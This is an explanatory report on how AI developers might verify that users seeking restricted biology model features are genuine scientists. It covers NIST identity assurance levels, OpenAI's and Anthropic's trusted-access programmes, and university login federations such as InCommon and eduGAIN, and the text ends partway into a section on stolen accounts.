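# Academic and government identity systems as a means of verifying scientific users of AI models

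## What an AI developer needs to know about a scientific user

Academic and government identity systems are the logins, registers and official credentials that universities, research funders and states use to confirm who a researcher is or where they work. Most exist for everyday purposes, such as giving a university's staff access to a journal subscription or letting a citizen deal with a tax office online. AI developers now have a use for them too, because some keep their most capable biology features for scientists they have vetted. These schemes, usually called trusted-access programmes, give vetted users a model or a lighter set of safeguards that the public does not get. To run one, a developer has to work out which of many strangers online are scientists.

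Developers restrict these features because the same biology can be used for medicine and for weapons. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology queries. In August 2026 it narrowed the block, which cut interventions by about 85% in its own tests, but it still sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that harmful work can look like ordinary research, since making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it targets. OpenAI, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, rejected waiting for a biological incident before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. The wording of a request often doesn't show whether its purpose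 is harmful. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but so does someone who wants a virus to escape immunity, and any explanation typed into the chat is easy to make up. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, add that software cannot yet reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so the person asking is easier to check.

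### Five facts that pass for one

When a postdoctoral researcher in a university virology group asks a developer for its less restricted biology model, the developer might have at least five questions about whether she is a genuine scientist. Answering one of them often doesn't answer the others.

A scientific user's identity is established if she is a real person and is who she says she is. A passport is strong evidence of this, but it doesn't show whether she knows any virology. The developer also needs to know who controls the account, meaning whether the person using it today is the person it was issued to. A user who passed every check in January may have lost her password to a phishing email in March, or lent her login to a colleague.

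Affiliation is a researcher's current relationship to her university, as staff, student or affiliate. It ends when her contract ends, and a clerk in the payroll office has the same "staff" affiliation as she does. The clerk lacks researcher standing, which is recognition by an organization that a person does genuine research or is qualified to do it. A funder gives her this recognition when it awards her a fellowship, and she keeps it through a gap between jobs, when she has no affiliation.

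Finally, the developer needs to know whether the people responsible for the user's work, perhaps a biosafety committee or the head of her group, have approved the particular project. Approval to study how antibodies bind to one strain of influenza does not cover altering a different virus.

In practice, one of these facts can be true of a user without the others. *Internet2 Helping Campuses with Identity Proofing* (West and Lewis, 2026) describes fraudsters who enrol at American universities under fake or stolen identities to collect financial aid. If they succeed, they have a working account and an accurate "student" affiliation, both under a false name. Standing and affiliation can also be genuine while intent remains unclear. In the biological cases that Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the people involved were working scientists. The company did not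 accuse them of intending harm, and it concluded that nobody can reliably judge intent from highly technical dual-use requests.

Some developers already ask for these facts separately. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form for organisations, requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Its terms limit use to work the institution has authorised. Some proposals are looser. For moderate-risk content, Wybitul suggests either Stripe Identity, a commercial service that checks identity documents, or ORCID, a register where researchers have a personal identifier and list their work. These cannot substitute for each other, because the document check helps establish who someone is, while the register mostly shows what they have done.

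A developer does not need to establish all five for every feature. In Wybitul's illustrative scheme for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to anyone, but users need an identity check to access protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR and a biosafety certificate to access material on viral surface proteins. The identity check is mainly meant to deter misuse and help trace a culprit afterwards, so a proven name and a well-guarded account may be enough. Deciding in advance who should see the riskiest material requires knowing more about the user.

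### How a login carries facts to a company

Identity proofing and authentication are easy to confuse. Identity proofing means checking, usually against official documents, that a person is who they say they are. An organisation typically does it once, when it opens the account. Authentication means checking, at every login, that the person logging in is the one to whom the organisation issued the account. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as proving possession and control of something already tied to the account, such as a password or a cryptographic device. Good authentication doesn't make up for poor proofing. If a university gives a security key to an impostor, the impostor can use it to log in for years.

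Suppose the developer lets the postdoc sign in with her university account. The developer's website sends her browser to the university's login server, which is the identity provider. She types her password there and approves a prompt on her phone, and the developer sees neither. The server then sends the developer an assertion, a signed message stating that she has just logged in. The assertion can also carry attributes, which are pieces of information such as her name, email address or affiliation. The developer is the relying party, the site or company that relies on information from an identity provider or other issuer. It decides whether to let her in by applying its own rules to the attributes, a step NIST calls authorising.

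A genuine assertion may contain little information about the user. An identity provider may send a derived value in place of the underlying one ("older than 18" instead of a date of birth), and it may replace the name with a meaningless identifier that lets one site recognise a returning visitor without learning who they are. A developer could then be certain that a member of staff at a given university has logged in, but know nothing else about them. The assertion's digital signature proves only which server sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. If the university copied a name from a web form without checking it, the signature will still be valid.

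Both sides also need to agree on terms for dealing with each other, which NIST calls a trust agreement. Negotiating one with every university separately would be impractical, so universities have formed identity federations, which are usually national groups of organisations that accept one another's logins under common rules. Federation saves both sides much duplicate work. The federation volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) explains that one provider can serve many separately run relying parties, and one relying party can accept several providers.

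### The NIST assurance levels

How reliable a name in an assertion is depends on the identity proofing behind it, meaning how thoroughly somebody checked who the person was. Organisations grade this thoroughness as an assurance level. The American scale comes from NIST Special Publication 800-63, whose current fourth revision dates from July 2025. NIST wrote it for federal agencies, and others may adopt it voluntarily. It does not bind AI developers, but it is the most convenient standard for assessing the systems that follow.

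*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides identity proofing into three steps. In resolution, the organisation gathers enough documents and details to single out one person. In validation, it confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate, for instance by checking official records. In verification, it confirms that the applicant is the person the documents were issued to, perhaps by comparing a live face with the photograph. This last step should catch someone using a stolen passport, which can pass the first two.

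The documents come in three strengths. A student card, a company staff card or a phone account is "fair" evidence. A plastic driving licence is "strong" because it carries a photograph and its issuer follows written procedures under public oversight. "Superior" evidence also contains data that the issuer has signed cryptographically, and the holder must have gone through an attended enrolment to get the evidence. Examples include passports with a chip, driving licences on a phone and the identity data in the European Union's digital wallet.

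NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* combines these strengths into three identity assurance levels, IAL1 to IAL3. A category below IAL1 requires no identity proofing, and an account in it need not correspond to any particular living person.

| Level | Documents | How the check takes place | Attacks it aims to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity proofing | None | No check required | None |
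| IAL1 | One piece, fair or better | Remotely or on site, with or without a member of staff | Automated mass sign-ups, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, or two strong, or one superior | As for IAL1, with tougher proof that the documents belong to the applicant | Basic forgery, stolen documents, common forms of deception |
| IAL3 | As for IAL2 | On site, with a trained agent attending; the organisation keeps a biometric sample | Advanced forgery and theft, elaborate deception, later denial by the user |

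In rough terms, the postdoc could use a university staff card with her photograph as her document at IAL1, though the organisation must also take a government identifier, such as a passport or social security number, and check it against a reliable source. Adding her driving licence meets the document requirement for IAL2. Her passport alone also meets it if somebody verifies the signed data on its chip. Otherwise, the passport counts only as strong evidence, and a photograph of the picture page needs a second document.

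NIST allows IAL2 identity proofing to be entirely automated and remote. An organisation can verify a person through an automated comparison of faces or other biometrics, a digital route such as logging in to an account connected with the identity document, or a route without automated biometrics. On the last route, the organisation may post a code to a confirmed home address, which NIST accepts while conceding that relatives and close associates can intercept the letter. The organisation has to record which route each person took and make that information available to relying parties. A cautious developer would want to check it, because two IAL2 identities can rest on rather different checks.

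IAL3 requires the same identity documents as IAL2, but the applicant must also go to a site controlled by the organisation checking her identity. There she deals with a trained agent, either in the room or by video at a secured kiosk. The organisation also issues or registers her first means of logging in during an attended session, so that the person whose identity was proven controls the account, at least at the outset.

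No level covers more than identity and that first link to an account. Temoshok and colleagues state that the guidelines do not cover decisions about whether someone is suitable for a service or entitled to it. Someone who has never studied biology can therefore hold an IAL3 identity.

### Six questions for every system

The systems in the following sections differ in age, purpose and technology, and their operators do not all use terms the same way. Asking the same six questions about each system makes them comparable.

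1. Who makes the statement? It may be a university, a funder, a government, a commercial checking service or the researcher. A university is the natural authority on who works there. On a person's legal identity, its word is as good as whatever its staff looked at when the person arrived.

2. What exactly does the statement cover? Each credential needs matching to one or more of the five facts. A message that someone belongs to a university covers affiliation, and a reader who takes it as evidence of research standing has added that part unaided.

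3. How did the issuer check it? Somebody may have examined a passport, consulted a payroll database, clicked a link in an email or done nothing. The technical quality of the message gives no clue.

4. How fresh is it? Names seldom change, but an affiliation can end on any Friday, and project approvals expire. OpenAI places the burden on its customers, who must report any material change in what they declared on the form.

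5. Whom does the system leave out? Wybitul warns that relying on certificates which some countries do not issue would shut out legitimate researchers there, and suggests manual approval in the meantime. Document checks have gaps of their own: Temoshok and colleagues list people with thin official records, with lost papers, or with names that databases match badly. Any test of affiliation also excludes the scientist who works alone.

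6. Can a private AI company obtain the statement and rely on it? Operators built many of these systems for public research or public services, and they decide who may connect, for what purpose and at what price. Even where a company can connect, it needs to know what the issuer promises, and what happens if the statement turns out to be wrong.

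## How AI developers verify biologists in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both vet biologists mainly through the organisations they work for. An organisation applies, describes its research, accepts extra contract terms and then takes responsibility for the people it gives access to. The methods the companies describe are application forms, contracts and, in Anthropic's case, a check of passports and other photo identity documents. Neither OpenAI's published requirements nor Anthropic's help pages mention ORCID or a university login as evidence that somebody is a scientist. In several places the companies promise verification without explaining how they do it.

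### What a biologist gains from verification

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, is available only to vetted users, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. When Fable's filters catch a biology question, a weaker model, currently Claude Opus 5, answers it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises against using Fable for professional biology research for now. Switching to Opus 5.5 doesn't help much, because it also passes dual-use biology questions to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

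Unverified biologists give up a lot, including abilities that drug researchers would want. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, while Opus 5 scored 29.0% in the earlier tests behind Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. For that release, Anthropic also had Mythos 5.1 design proteins to bind to 12 targets and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15% in protein design.

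### OpenAI's agreements with institutions

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research lets vetted organisations use its mainline models for biological work. Organisations that want its most capable biology models have to apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. The Trusted Access requirements don't describe how OpenAI vets those applicants, so the checks may differ.

If the postdoc's university wants Trusted Access, someone with authority to act for it fills in the form, describes the research and serves as the contact. OpenAI requires this person's identity, affiliation and authority to be "verifiable". Writing to an address on the university's email domain, inspecting a passport or telephoning the research office would each fit that word, but OpenAI doesn't say which of these it does, if any. It can ask for more documents before approval and for as long as the access lasts.

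Much of the rest of the form consists of contractual promises. The university warrants that everything on the form is true. Giving false information, or failing to tell OpenAI in writing when something changes, is a material breach, which normally allows the other party to end the agreement. The person signing declares that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge "after due inquiry". These promises give OpenAI remedies against a university that lied, but they don't help it detect the lie beforehand.

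The signatory also confirms that they have obtained all the internal approvals needed to join the programme, which is weaker than approval of a particular project. A vice-president for research could agree that the university should join even if no one on the biosafety committee had seen the postdoc's experiments. OpenAI also holds customers to the uses described in their approved application, but its published requirements don't include a committee's approval letter.

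The programme's permitted uses range from vaccine development and genomics to regulatory compliance, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means investors' checks on biotechnology companies. Some legitimate users will therefore not be researchers. OpenAI asks whether an organisation has a proper reason to do biological work, which is a looser test than whether each user has standing as a researcher.

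OpenAI leaves much of the supervision of individuals to the customer. The addendum to the form lists representations for the customer to tick where they apply. These include channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks "where appropriate", and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. Customers must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

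This division of labour makes some sense because a university knows when a postdoc's contract ends, and her colleagues may notice that she has started asking about a virus nobody in the group studies. OpenAI would struggle to learn either fact. But the arrangement depends on the university doing the reviews, and OpenAI doesn't describe any routine audit of them. A large drug company probably already has an insider-threat lead, while a university department may have to appoint one. In a start-up with four employees, the lead is likely to be one of the users being monitored.

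OpenAI gives customers a reason to take this seriously by making them cover its costs if a third party brings a claim over use of their access credentials in breach of the terms. The only exception, which might apply to some public universities, is for government bodies that cannot legally accept such a clause. The clause probably encourages customers to prevent ordinary lapses, but it is less convincing as protection against a catastrophe, because the damage from a deliberately released pathogen could exceed what a university can pay.

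OpenAI also has a special access programme for "select institutions" that already hold service agreements with it, so an institution must be a customer before any scientific vetting begins. It requests an application from its account representative. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company considers the intended use and indicators of governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks material associated with weaponisation and monitors for abuse.

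Asking about biosafety controls is useful because they help show whether anybody competent supervises the laboratory, which an identity document can't do. But OpenAI doesn't publish the full set of indicators, the evidence it accepts or the standard an institution has to meet. It also doesn't explain how this programme relates to Trusted Access for Biology Research, although both serve vetted organisations that find the ordinary safeguards too restrictive.

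### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified life sciences organisations access to the company's most capable models for internal research and development. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it had enrolled only the programme's first participants, and Research & Development World described the programme as invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations. Anthropic has since opened applications to organisations that do legitimate life sciences research and find that its safeguards get in the way. People who want to hear whether their organisation may be eligible can also fill in a short sign-up form, *Claude Mythos access*.

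According to secondary accounts of the programme's announcement on 17 September 2026, teams hold standard grants that they renew every year, while a high-risk grant covers a single project and comes up for renewal every six months. If those accounts are right, the high-risk grant is the closest that either company comes to approving a particular piece of work, and the renewals limit how outdated the information about a user can get. Postdocs can still join or leave a laboratory between annual renewals.

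Anthropic's wording leaves some doubt about whether a scientist can apply alone, so an independent biologist would be unwise to count on being accepted. In September the company referred to "vetted individuals and organizations", and it still invites "life sciences researchers" to apply. It describes the recipients of Mythos 5.2 as vetted "life scientists" in one place and as "a set of vetted organizations" in another. Its help page on the programme mentions only organisations.

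The US government influences who gets access, though it isn't clear how much. Anthropic developed the programme in partnership with the government, and in September it was coordinating with officials to extend access to more domestic and international partners. An earlier model, Mythos 5, was subject to export controls, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations only after the government approved. Anthropic doesn't say on its release pages whether officials examine individual applicants or only helped to design the scheme. A virologist in Nairobi or São Paulo might be ruled out because of where her institute is, before anyone looks at her research.

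These pages don't explain how Anthropic verifies a life sciences organisation either, and they use the words "vetted" and "verified" without giving criteria. Verification could mean checking that a company is on a business register or having a biosafety specialist visit the site, which would justify very different amounts of trust.

Anthropic also monitors vetted Mythos users for misuse, and by default keeps their data for 30 days to do so. Monitoring can catch some of what a check at enrolment misses. For example, if somebody steals a postdoc's password after she has been approved, a sudden run of questions about making a toxin might stand out. Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud storage and runs automated monitoring on them there. By default, the customer does any human review. A university using this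 system would therefore vouch for its scientists when they enrol and also judge their conduct afterwards.

### Checking identity documents with Persona

The best-documented check at either company is a commercial identity check unrelated to science. Anthropic has begun asking some users to verify their identity through Persona, a company that checks identity documents, when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine safety checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and a phone with a camera, and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

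In NIST's terms, the document check is validation and the selfie is verification. Anthropic doesn't claim any NIST assurance level for the process, and the documents alone suggest it would often fall short of IAL2. A driving licence alone isn't enough for that level, and a passport alone is enough only if Persona verifies its chip, a step Anthropic doesn't mention. Anthropic also refuses driving licences held on a phone, which NIST puts in its highest class of evidence, so a user with one has to use a document that NIST rates lower. Anthropic may have practical reasons for this, such as the difficulty of supporting many digital formats.

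Anthropic also refuses student cards and employee badges. This is sensible for identity proofing, because the quality of such cards varies and Persona would have trouble recognising thousands of designs. But it means a scientist can finish the process without showing any connection to a university.

People verifying on behalf of an organisation also supply its legal name, address and business registration number, and one of them shows a photo identity document. These can show that the organisation legally exists and that the person is real. They don't show that the person works there or is authorised to speak for it, since registration details are often public and anyone could copy them. A registration number also doesn't show whether the organisation works in biology. Anthropic might ask for other evidence on these points, but it doesn't describe any.

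Applicants to the Life Sciences Verification Program may go through Persona, but this is a guess, because Anthropic's published account of the Persona check doesn't name the programme.

### Verified principal investigators

Anthropic verifies individual academics to decide who qualifies for a discount. Its Team plan for scientists, launched in August 2026, gives research groups free or cheap subscriptions for a year. Applicants must lead a research group as a principal investigator, or hold an equivalent position, at an accredited university or nonprofit research institute. According to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, they confirm their affiliation, briefly describe their research and usually get an answer within five to seven business days.

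A wait of that length suggests that someone reviews the applications, though Anthropic doesn't say what the reviewer checks. An official email address or a page on the university's website would be enough to decide most cases quickly. The plan includes single sign-on, which lets members log in with their institutional accounts. Anthropic presents this as an administrative feature and doesn't say that it uses the login to confirm where members work.

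Once Anthropic has verified the investigator, she adds the rest of her laboratory herself. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) allows up to 25 seats and one plan per laboratory. Anthropic decides eligibility at its sole discretion and can suspend an account whose owner adds ineligible people to get more cheap seats. The postdoc would therefore get her seat because her supervisor vouched for her. Her supervisor knows whether she works in the group, so this is some evidence that she does, but Anthropic doesn't mention any separate check on her.

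The stakes are low enough to make this reasonable. A standard seat normally costs $20 a month, so an impostor who filled all 25 would save $6,000 over the year. Anthropic can correct that mistake by cancelling the discount. It also ends the discount if a group goes 90 days without using Claude, but this check can't confirm that the account's owner still has a laboratory.

Passing this check doesn't open the restricted biology features. Anthropic said at the launch, in *Expanding support for scientists*, that biology and chemistry researchers on the plan would stay limited to Opus-class models for now. The head of a virology group can therefore be verified for billing purposes but still be treated as an unverified member of the public when she asks Fable about her virus. Similarly, Anthropic's AI for Science programme asks applicants for details of their team and project, but the credits it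 offers, up to $50,000 per project, pay for Anthropic's standard models.

The Team plan also has different eligibility rules from the Life Sciences Verification Program. It excludes for-profit companies, contract research organisations and industrial research teams, all of which might have good reasons to use Mythos for drug development. A developer that reused the list of verified investigators as a list of trusted biologists would exclude researchers at these organisations and include mathematicians and computer scientists, who qualify for the discount but may never have worked with a pathogen.

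### AlphaFold 3 and declared affiliation

Some developers give the model to scientists who state where they work. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that attach to them. The company published the code in November 2024 but held back the weights, the numbers learned in training that the code needs to make predictions. Researchers requested the weights through an online form. The release terms limited them to non-commercial use by bodies such as universities and research institutes, and Google DeepMind granted access at its sole discretion.

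Those terms separated commercial users from non-commercial ones, but did not distinguish safe users from dangerous ones. A university historian formally qualified under them, but a biologist at a drug company did not.

Releasing weights makes the first check much more important. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on servers they control or contract for, so they can notice strange requests or close an account. A researcher who has downloaded weights can run them where the developer can't monitor their use, and can pass a copy to somebody else. The licence may forbid sharing, but the developer can't enforce it without learning of the violation. The copy still works even if the researcher's declared affiliation was false or ends a month later.

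### Which facts the programmes establish

The table shows whether and how each of these programmes checks the five facts a developer might want to know about the postdoc. "Undisclosed" means the company requires or promises a check but does not publish the method.

| Programme | Identity | Account control | Affiliation | Researcher standing | Project approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Applicant's checked; method undisclosed | Customer must report suspected compromise | Applicant's checked; method undisclosed | OpenAI reviews the organisation's purpose; no stated test for each user | Customer's word |
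| OpenAI, special access programme | No stated check of individuals | No stated check | Institution already has a contract; no stated check of individuals | No stated test | OpenAI weighs biosafety controls and intended use; method undisclosed |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Undisclosed | Monitoring may reveal misuse | Organisation vetted; method undisclosed | Organisation must do legitimate research; method undisclosed | Reportedly covered by high-risk grants |
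| Anthropic, document check | Government photo document, sometimes with a selfie | Covers the moment of the check | Not covered; organisations give registration details | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic, Team plan for scientists | No stated check | No stated check | Investigator's checked, method undisclosed; members on her word | Investigator must lead a group; method undisclosed | Not covered |
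| AlphaFold 3 weights, 2024 terms | Applicant's word | Does not apply to downloaded weights | Applicant's word, subject to Google DeepMind's discretion | No stated test | Not covered |

Identity is the only fact about applicants with a published method for checking it, but it reveals the least about whether someone is a biologist. The clearest test of an individual's standing, which requires the applicant to lead a research group, determines who qualifies for a subscription discount. For the restricted biology models, both companies mainly assess the organisation and rely on it to choose suitable users.

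That reliance is easier to defend for a university with a working biosafety office than for a company that registered last month, and outsiders can't tell how differently OpenAI and Anthropic treat the two. It also means that access depends heavily on the organisation's internal list of users. If the postdoc's university gives access to everyone with a "staff" account, payroll clerks can use the biology model too, and OpenAI's published requirements don't show that it would notice.

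## University login through InCommon and eduGAIN

When an AI developer approves a university and lets it choose the users, the university will probably record its choices in its own account directory, which its login server checks when someone signs in. Universities have spent about two decades connecting these servers so that outside websites can accept campus logins. In the United States they do this through InCommon, a federation within Internet2, which is a consortium of universities and research bodies. By its own count, InCommon has over 1,000 participating organisations. GÉANT, an association of European research networks, operates eduGAIN, which connects InCommon with similar federations abroad.

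A developer that joined could get an up-to-date message from a scientist's university each time she logged in, without first negotiating with that university. The message would be hard to forge, but it would contain little information about whether she is a scientist.

### One login, step by step

Suppose a developer has registered its biology model with InCommon, and the postdoc from the virology group opens the model's site. She picks her university from a list, and the site redirects her browser to the university's login server with a request for an assertion. She logs in there.

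The server looks her up in the university's directory, collects attributes and writes an assertion in SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), the format that most academic logins use. According to Internet2's *Supported Service Provider Configuration Pages*, the server creates a new, short-lived assertion for each session, then signs and encrypts it. Her browser carries it back to the developer, whose software checks the signature before relying on the contents. Internet2's sample response also has fields for its destination and for the request it answers. These fields make it hard to capture an assertion meant for a library database and use it on an AI company's site.

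The university's server gathers a researcher's attributes at each login, so the affiliation it reports is as current as the university's records. If the university closes her account on the day her contract ends, her next login fails. But the personnel office may take weeks to update its records, and a developer that keeps users signed in for a month won't learn about the change until she has to log in again.

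### Signed metadata

Anyone can sign a message, so the developer needs to confirm that the signature belongs to the university. It does this using the federation's metadata, a published list of every member's servers. Each member gives the federation its server addresses and a certificate containing the key for checking its signatures. The federation combines these entries and signs the list.

The developer obtains the federation's key once, from a source it trusts. It uses that key to check the list, and then uses the university's key from the list to check the postdoc's assertion. The university looks up the developer in the same way, which stops its server from sending her details to an unregistered site. The developer and the university have no contract with each other, but each has an agreement with a federation.

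The list has to stay current, because a university may replace a key after a break-in. eduGAIN's records show that in January 2025, Australia's list expired one week after it was created, and the list from China's larger federation expired after four weeks. A developer that refreshes the list daily would pick up a change much sooner.

A compromised server at one university could send a validly signed assertion about "staff" at another. The metadata therefore lists the internet domains each server may use in its statements. *Deployment Guidance for REFEDS * Access Entity Categories for InCommon Federation Participants* (Boomer, Bush and colleagues, 2024) tells services to reject identifiers from any other domain, and warns that services that skip this check risk accepting impostors.

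### What the federations check

InCommon checks organisations and their servers. It identifies one authoritative identity provider for each organisation, and members sign a participation agreement. Companies that sell services to universities can join as "Sponsored Partners". InCommon also sets minimum rules for members, called Baseline Expectations, and follows up when a member fails to meet them. In one round of enforcement, InCommon pursued services that lacked required encryption. It also found that Regis University no longer used the identity provider it had registered. Such checks are useful because an attacker could exploit an unmonitored login server.

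InCommon doesn't check the identity of individual users, so someone who enrolls at a university under a false name, as in the financial-aid fraud cases that West and Lewis describe, gets a login that works across the federation like anyone else's.

eduGAIN extends the arrangement across borders. Each national federation sends it a list of servers, and eduGAIN checks the format, merges the lists and publishes the result. It began operating in April 2011 with the German and Spanish federations, and InCommon had joined by March 2016, when Campus Technology's *InCommon Extends Trust Services Internationally* (2016) reported that American members could now deal with institutions in 38 other countries. On 3 December 2025, Vaghetti (2025), in *eduGAIN Update*, counted 83 federations and 6,184 identity providers.

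Member federations agree to a common policy, but eduGAIN doesn't specify how thoroughly they must vet their own members. Each federation describes its procedure in a registration practice statement. According to GÉANT's *OpenID Federation side meeting TIIME 2026* (2026), a set of meeting notes, eduGAIN has no requirements for what these statements contain and doesn't require federations to update them. According to the notes, some countries also have no register of legal entities, so federations there can't look applicants up in one.

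A developer that accepted every eduGAIN login would rely on more than 80 admission procedures of varying quality. Each metadata entry lists the federation that registered it, so the developer could instead accept universities from federations whose procedures it has read, and review other universities individually.

### What arrives with the login

The table shows what the postdoc's university might send if it released one of the fuller attribute sets in use. The values are invented.

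| Attribute | Example | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| subject-id | k7f3q9@example.edu | A lasting identifier for her, the same at every site that receives it |
| displayName, givenName, sn | Maria Okafor; Maria; Okafor | The name the university has for her |
| mail | m.okafor@example.edu | Her email address |
| schacHomeOrganization | example.edu | Which organisation she belongs to |
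| eduPersonScopedAffiliation | member@example.edu; staff@example.edu | Her broad relationship to the university |
| eduPersonAssurance | A standard code | How reliable the university considers her identity to be |

The name in a university login may not match the user's passport. In draft guidance released for comment, InCommon (2024) says universities may send either a legal or a preferred name, and suggests that preferred names usually work better because sites mostly use them to greet people. That is sensible for a shared document editor, but a developer matching logins to passport checks would have to deal with people called Liz whose documents call them Elizabeth.

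None of these attributes shows that she works on viruses. A university can send another attribute, eduPersonEntitlement, to help a site decide what a user may do. In principle, the university could use it to mark people whom its biosafety office has approved for a restricted biology model. The university and the developer would first have to agree on what the mark meant, and the university would have to keep the list of approved people up to date.

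### The eight affiliation values

An affiliation is one of eight words permitted by the specification, Internet2 (2016), followed by the university's domain. A person can have several affiliations at once. The user in Internet2's sample response, for example, is a member, a faculty member, an employee and an alum. The meanings below come from the Australian Access Federation (AAF), and the examples show how different two people described by the same word can be.

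| Value | Meaning | Two people who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| faculty | Academic or research staff | A virologist and a historian |
| student | Undergraduate or postgraduate | A doctoral student in microbiology and a first-year law student |
| staff | All staff | The postdoc and a payroll clerk |
| employee | An employee other than staff, such as a contractor | A contract laboratory technician and a contract electrician |
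| member | Anyone above, plus others with normal privileges, such as visiting scholars | A visiting immunologist and a visiting poet |
| affiliate | Someone whose relationship falls short of full membership | A doctor who collaborates with a laboratory and a supplier's engineer |
| alum | A graduate | A vaccine developer and anybody else with a degree |
| library-walk-in | Someone physically present in the library | A retired biologist and a passer-by |

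No value on the list indicates a person's discipline, competence or purpose. The specification says the attribute is meant to convey "broad-category affiliation assertions", which is roughly what a publisher needs. AARC's *Guidelines for expressing affiliation information* explains that most services working from institutional subscriptions check whether someone is a "member". They turn away people who are only an "affiliate" or a "library-walk-in", because the subscription doesn't cover them.

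A developer that accepted any successful university login would be less strict than these publishers. It might admit people who graduated decades ago, if their university still lets them log in, or a member of the public using a library terminal. Accepting only "faculty" would exclude most doctoral students, who do much of the lab work, and would still admit the historian. It might also exclude the postdoc. She would probably be faculty under Australia's definition, but a university elsewhere might classify her as staff, or as an affiliate if an outside fellowship pays her salary.

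These differences between countries are a known problem. eduID.at, the Austrian federation, refers its members to a white paper on which values to avoid in international use, published by REFEDS, a group that writes shared standards for academic federations. REFEDS also set up a subcommittee to review the list of values after requests for additions such as "contractor". That addition would make people's employment status clearer, but it would not distinguish a contractor who works in a high-containment laboratory from one who works in the car park.

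### Why universities send little to new sites

Even these limited details often don't reach a new site. InCommon's *Research & Scholarship Category*, an older guide, explains that most campuses share no user information with a site until someone has reviewed its purpose, policies and practices. It would take a huge amount of work for thousands of universities to review thousands of services separately. More recently, Kremers, Sidorova and colleagues (2026), in *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator*, called the release of user attributes one of the biggest barriers for services in eduGAIN.

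Federations try to reduce this work by reviewing a service once and giving it a label that universities can recognise automatically. The most established label is Research and Scholarship. REFEDS's *Research and Scholarship Entity Category* (2014) requires a participating university to send every service with the label a lasting identifier, a name and an email address. Affiliation, which is probably what an AI developer wants most, is optional. A university also has to do this only for "a significant subset" of its users, which may not include the postdoc.

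A newer label, Personalized Access, fixes part of this. It also requires the university to send affiliation, the name of the organisation and the assurance code, which completes the set in the first table. REFEDS published the current version in 2023, and Kremers and colleagues considered it still too new to include in their 2025 adoption figures. They counted 2,125 identity providers out of 6,202, or about 34%, that supported Research and Scholarship at the end of that year. A developer with the Research and Scholarship label would still have to approach the other two thirds of universities itself.

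### Whether an AI service would qualify

Being a company doesn't disqualify an AI developer. Under InCommon's older guide, eligibility depends on the service's purpose, not its commercial status. The REFEDS rules require a service to support research and scholarship "at least in part", and the federation must check that it enhances the research of some of its users. The standard examples of eligible services are wikis, blogs and grant management tools.

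A general chatbot would probably struggle to qualify, because its maker would have to explain why a product for everybody belongs in a category for research tools. The label also can't be used for access to licensed content such as electronic journals, and a subscription to an AI model looks somewhat like a journal subscription. A separate service for biologists, with shared projects and a clear need to know who the users are, would have a better case. Boomer and colleagues advise registering each part of a platform separately when the parts need different user data, which would suit this approach. In Britain, the applicant must also show that an existing member supports the application, according to the UK federation's *REFEDS R&S (Research and Scholarship) Entity Category*.

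Within InCommon, a service must qualify for Research and Scholarship before it can have Personalized Access. A developer that did not qualify for Research and Scholarship would therefore have neither route to automatic release of names.

Approval would also restrict what the developer could do with the names. Under the participation agreement quoted in InCommon's older guide, a member needs the other member's written permission to store identity information permanently, disclose it, or use it for anything except its intended purpose. This could seriously hinder a company that wants to keep records in case of an investigation, or to warn another AI company about a user it has banned. The developer could ask for permission, but then it would be back to negotiating with universities one by one.

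Services that don't need names have an easier option, because InCommon lets any service register for Pseudonymous Access. The university then sends the user's organisation, affiliation and assurance code, along with an identifier that differs from site to site. The developer could use the identifier to recognise a returning user and close an account. If it suspected misuse, it could send the identifier to the university, which created it and should be able to work out whose it is. But a banned user could go to another AI company, which would receive a different identifier and could not connect the two accounts.

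This might be enough for moderately sensitive features, but for the most dangerous capabilities a developer would probably want the name before granting access.

### Stolen accounts

A university login also gives attackers a new way in, because a password stolen from the postdoc now opens the biology model as well as her email. Federations have one standard for responding to a theft and another that makes a stolen password less useful.

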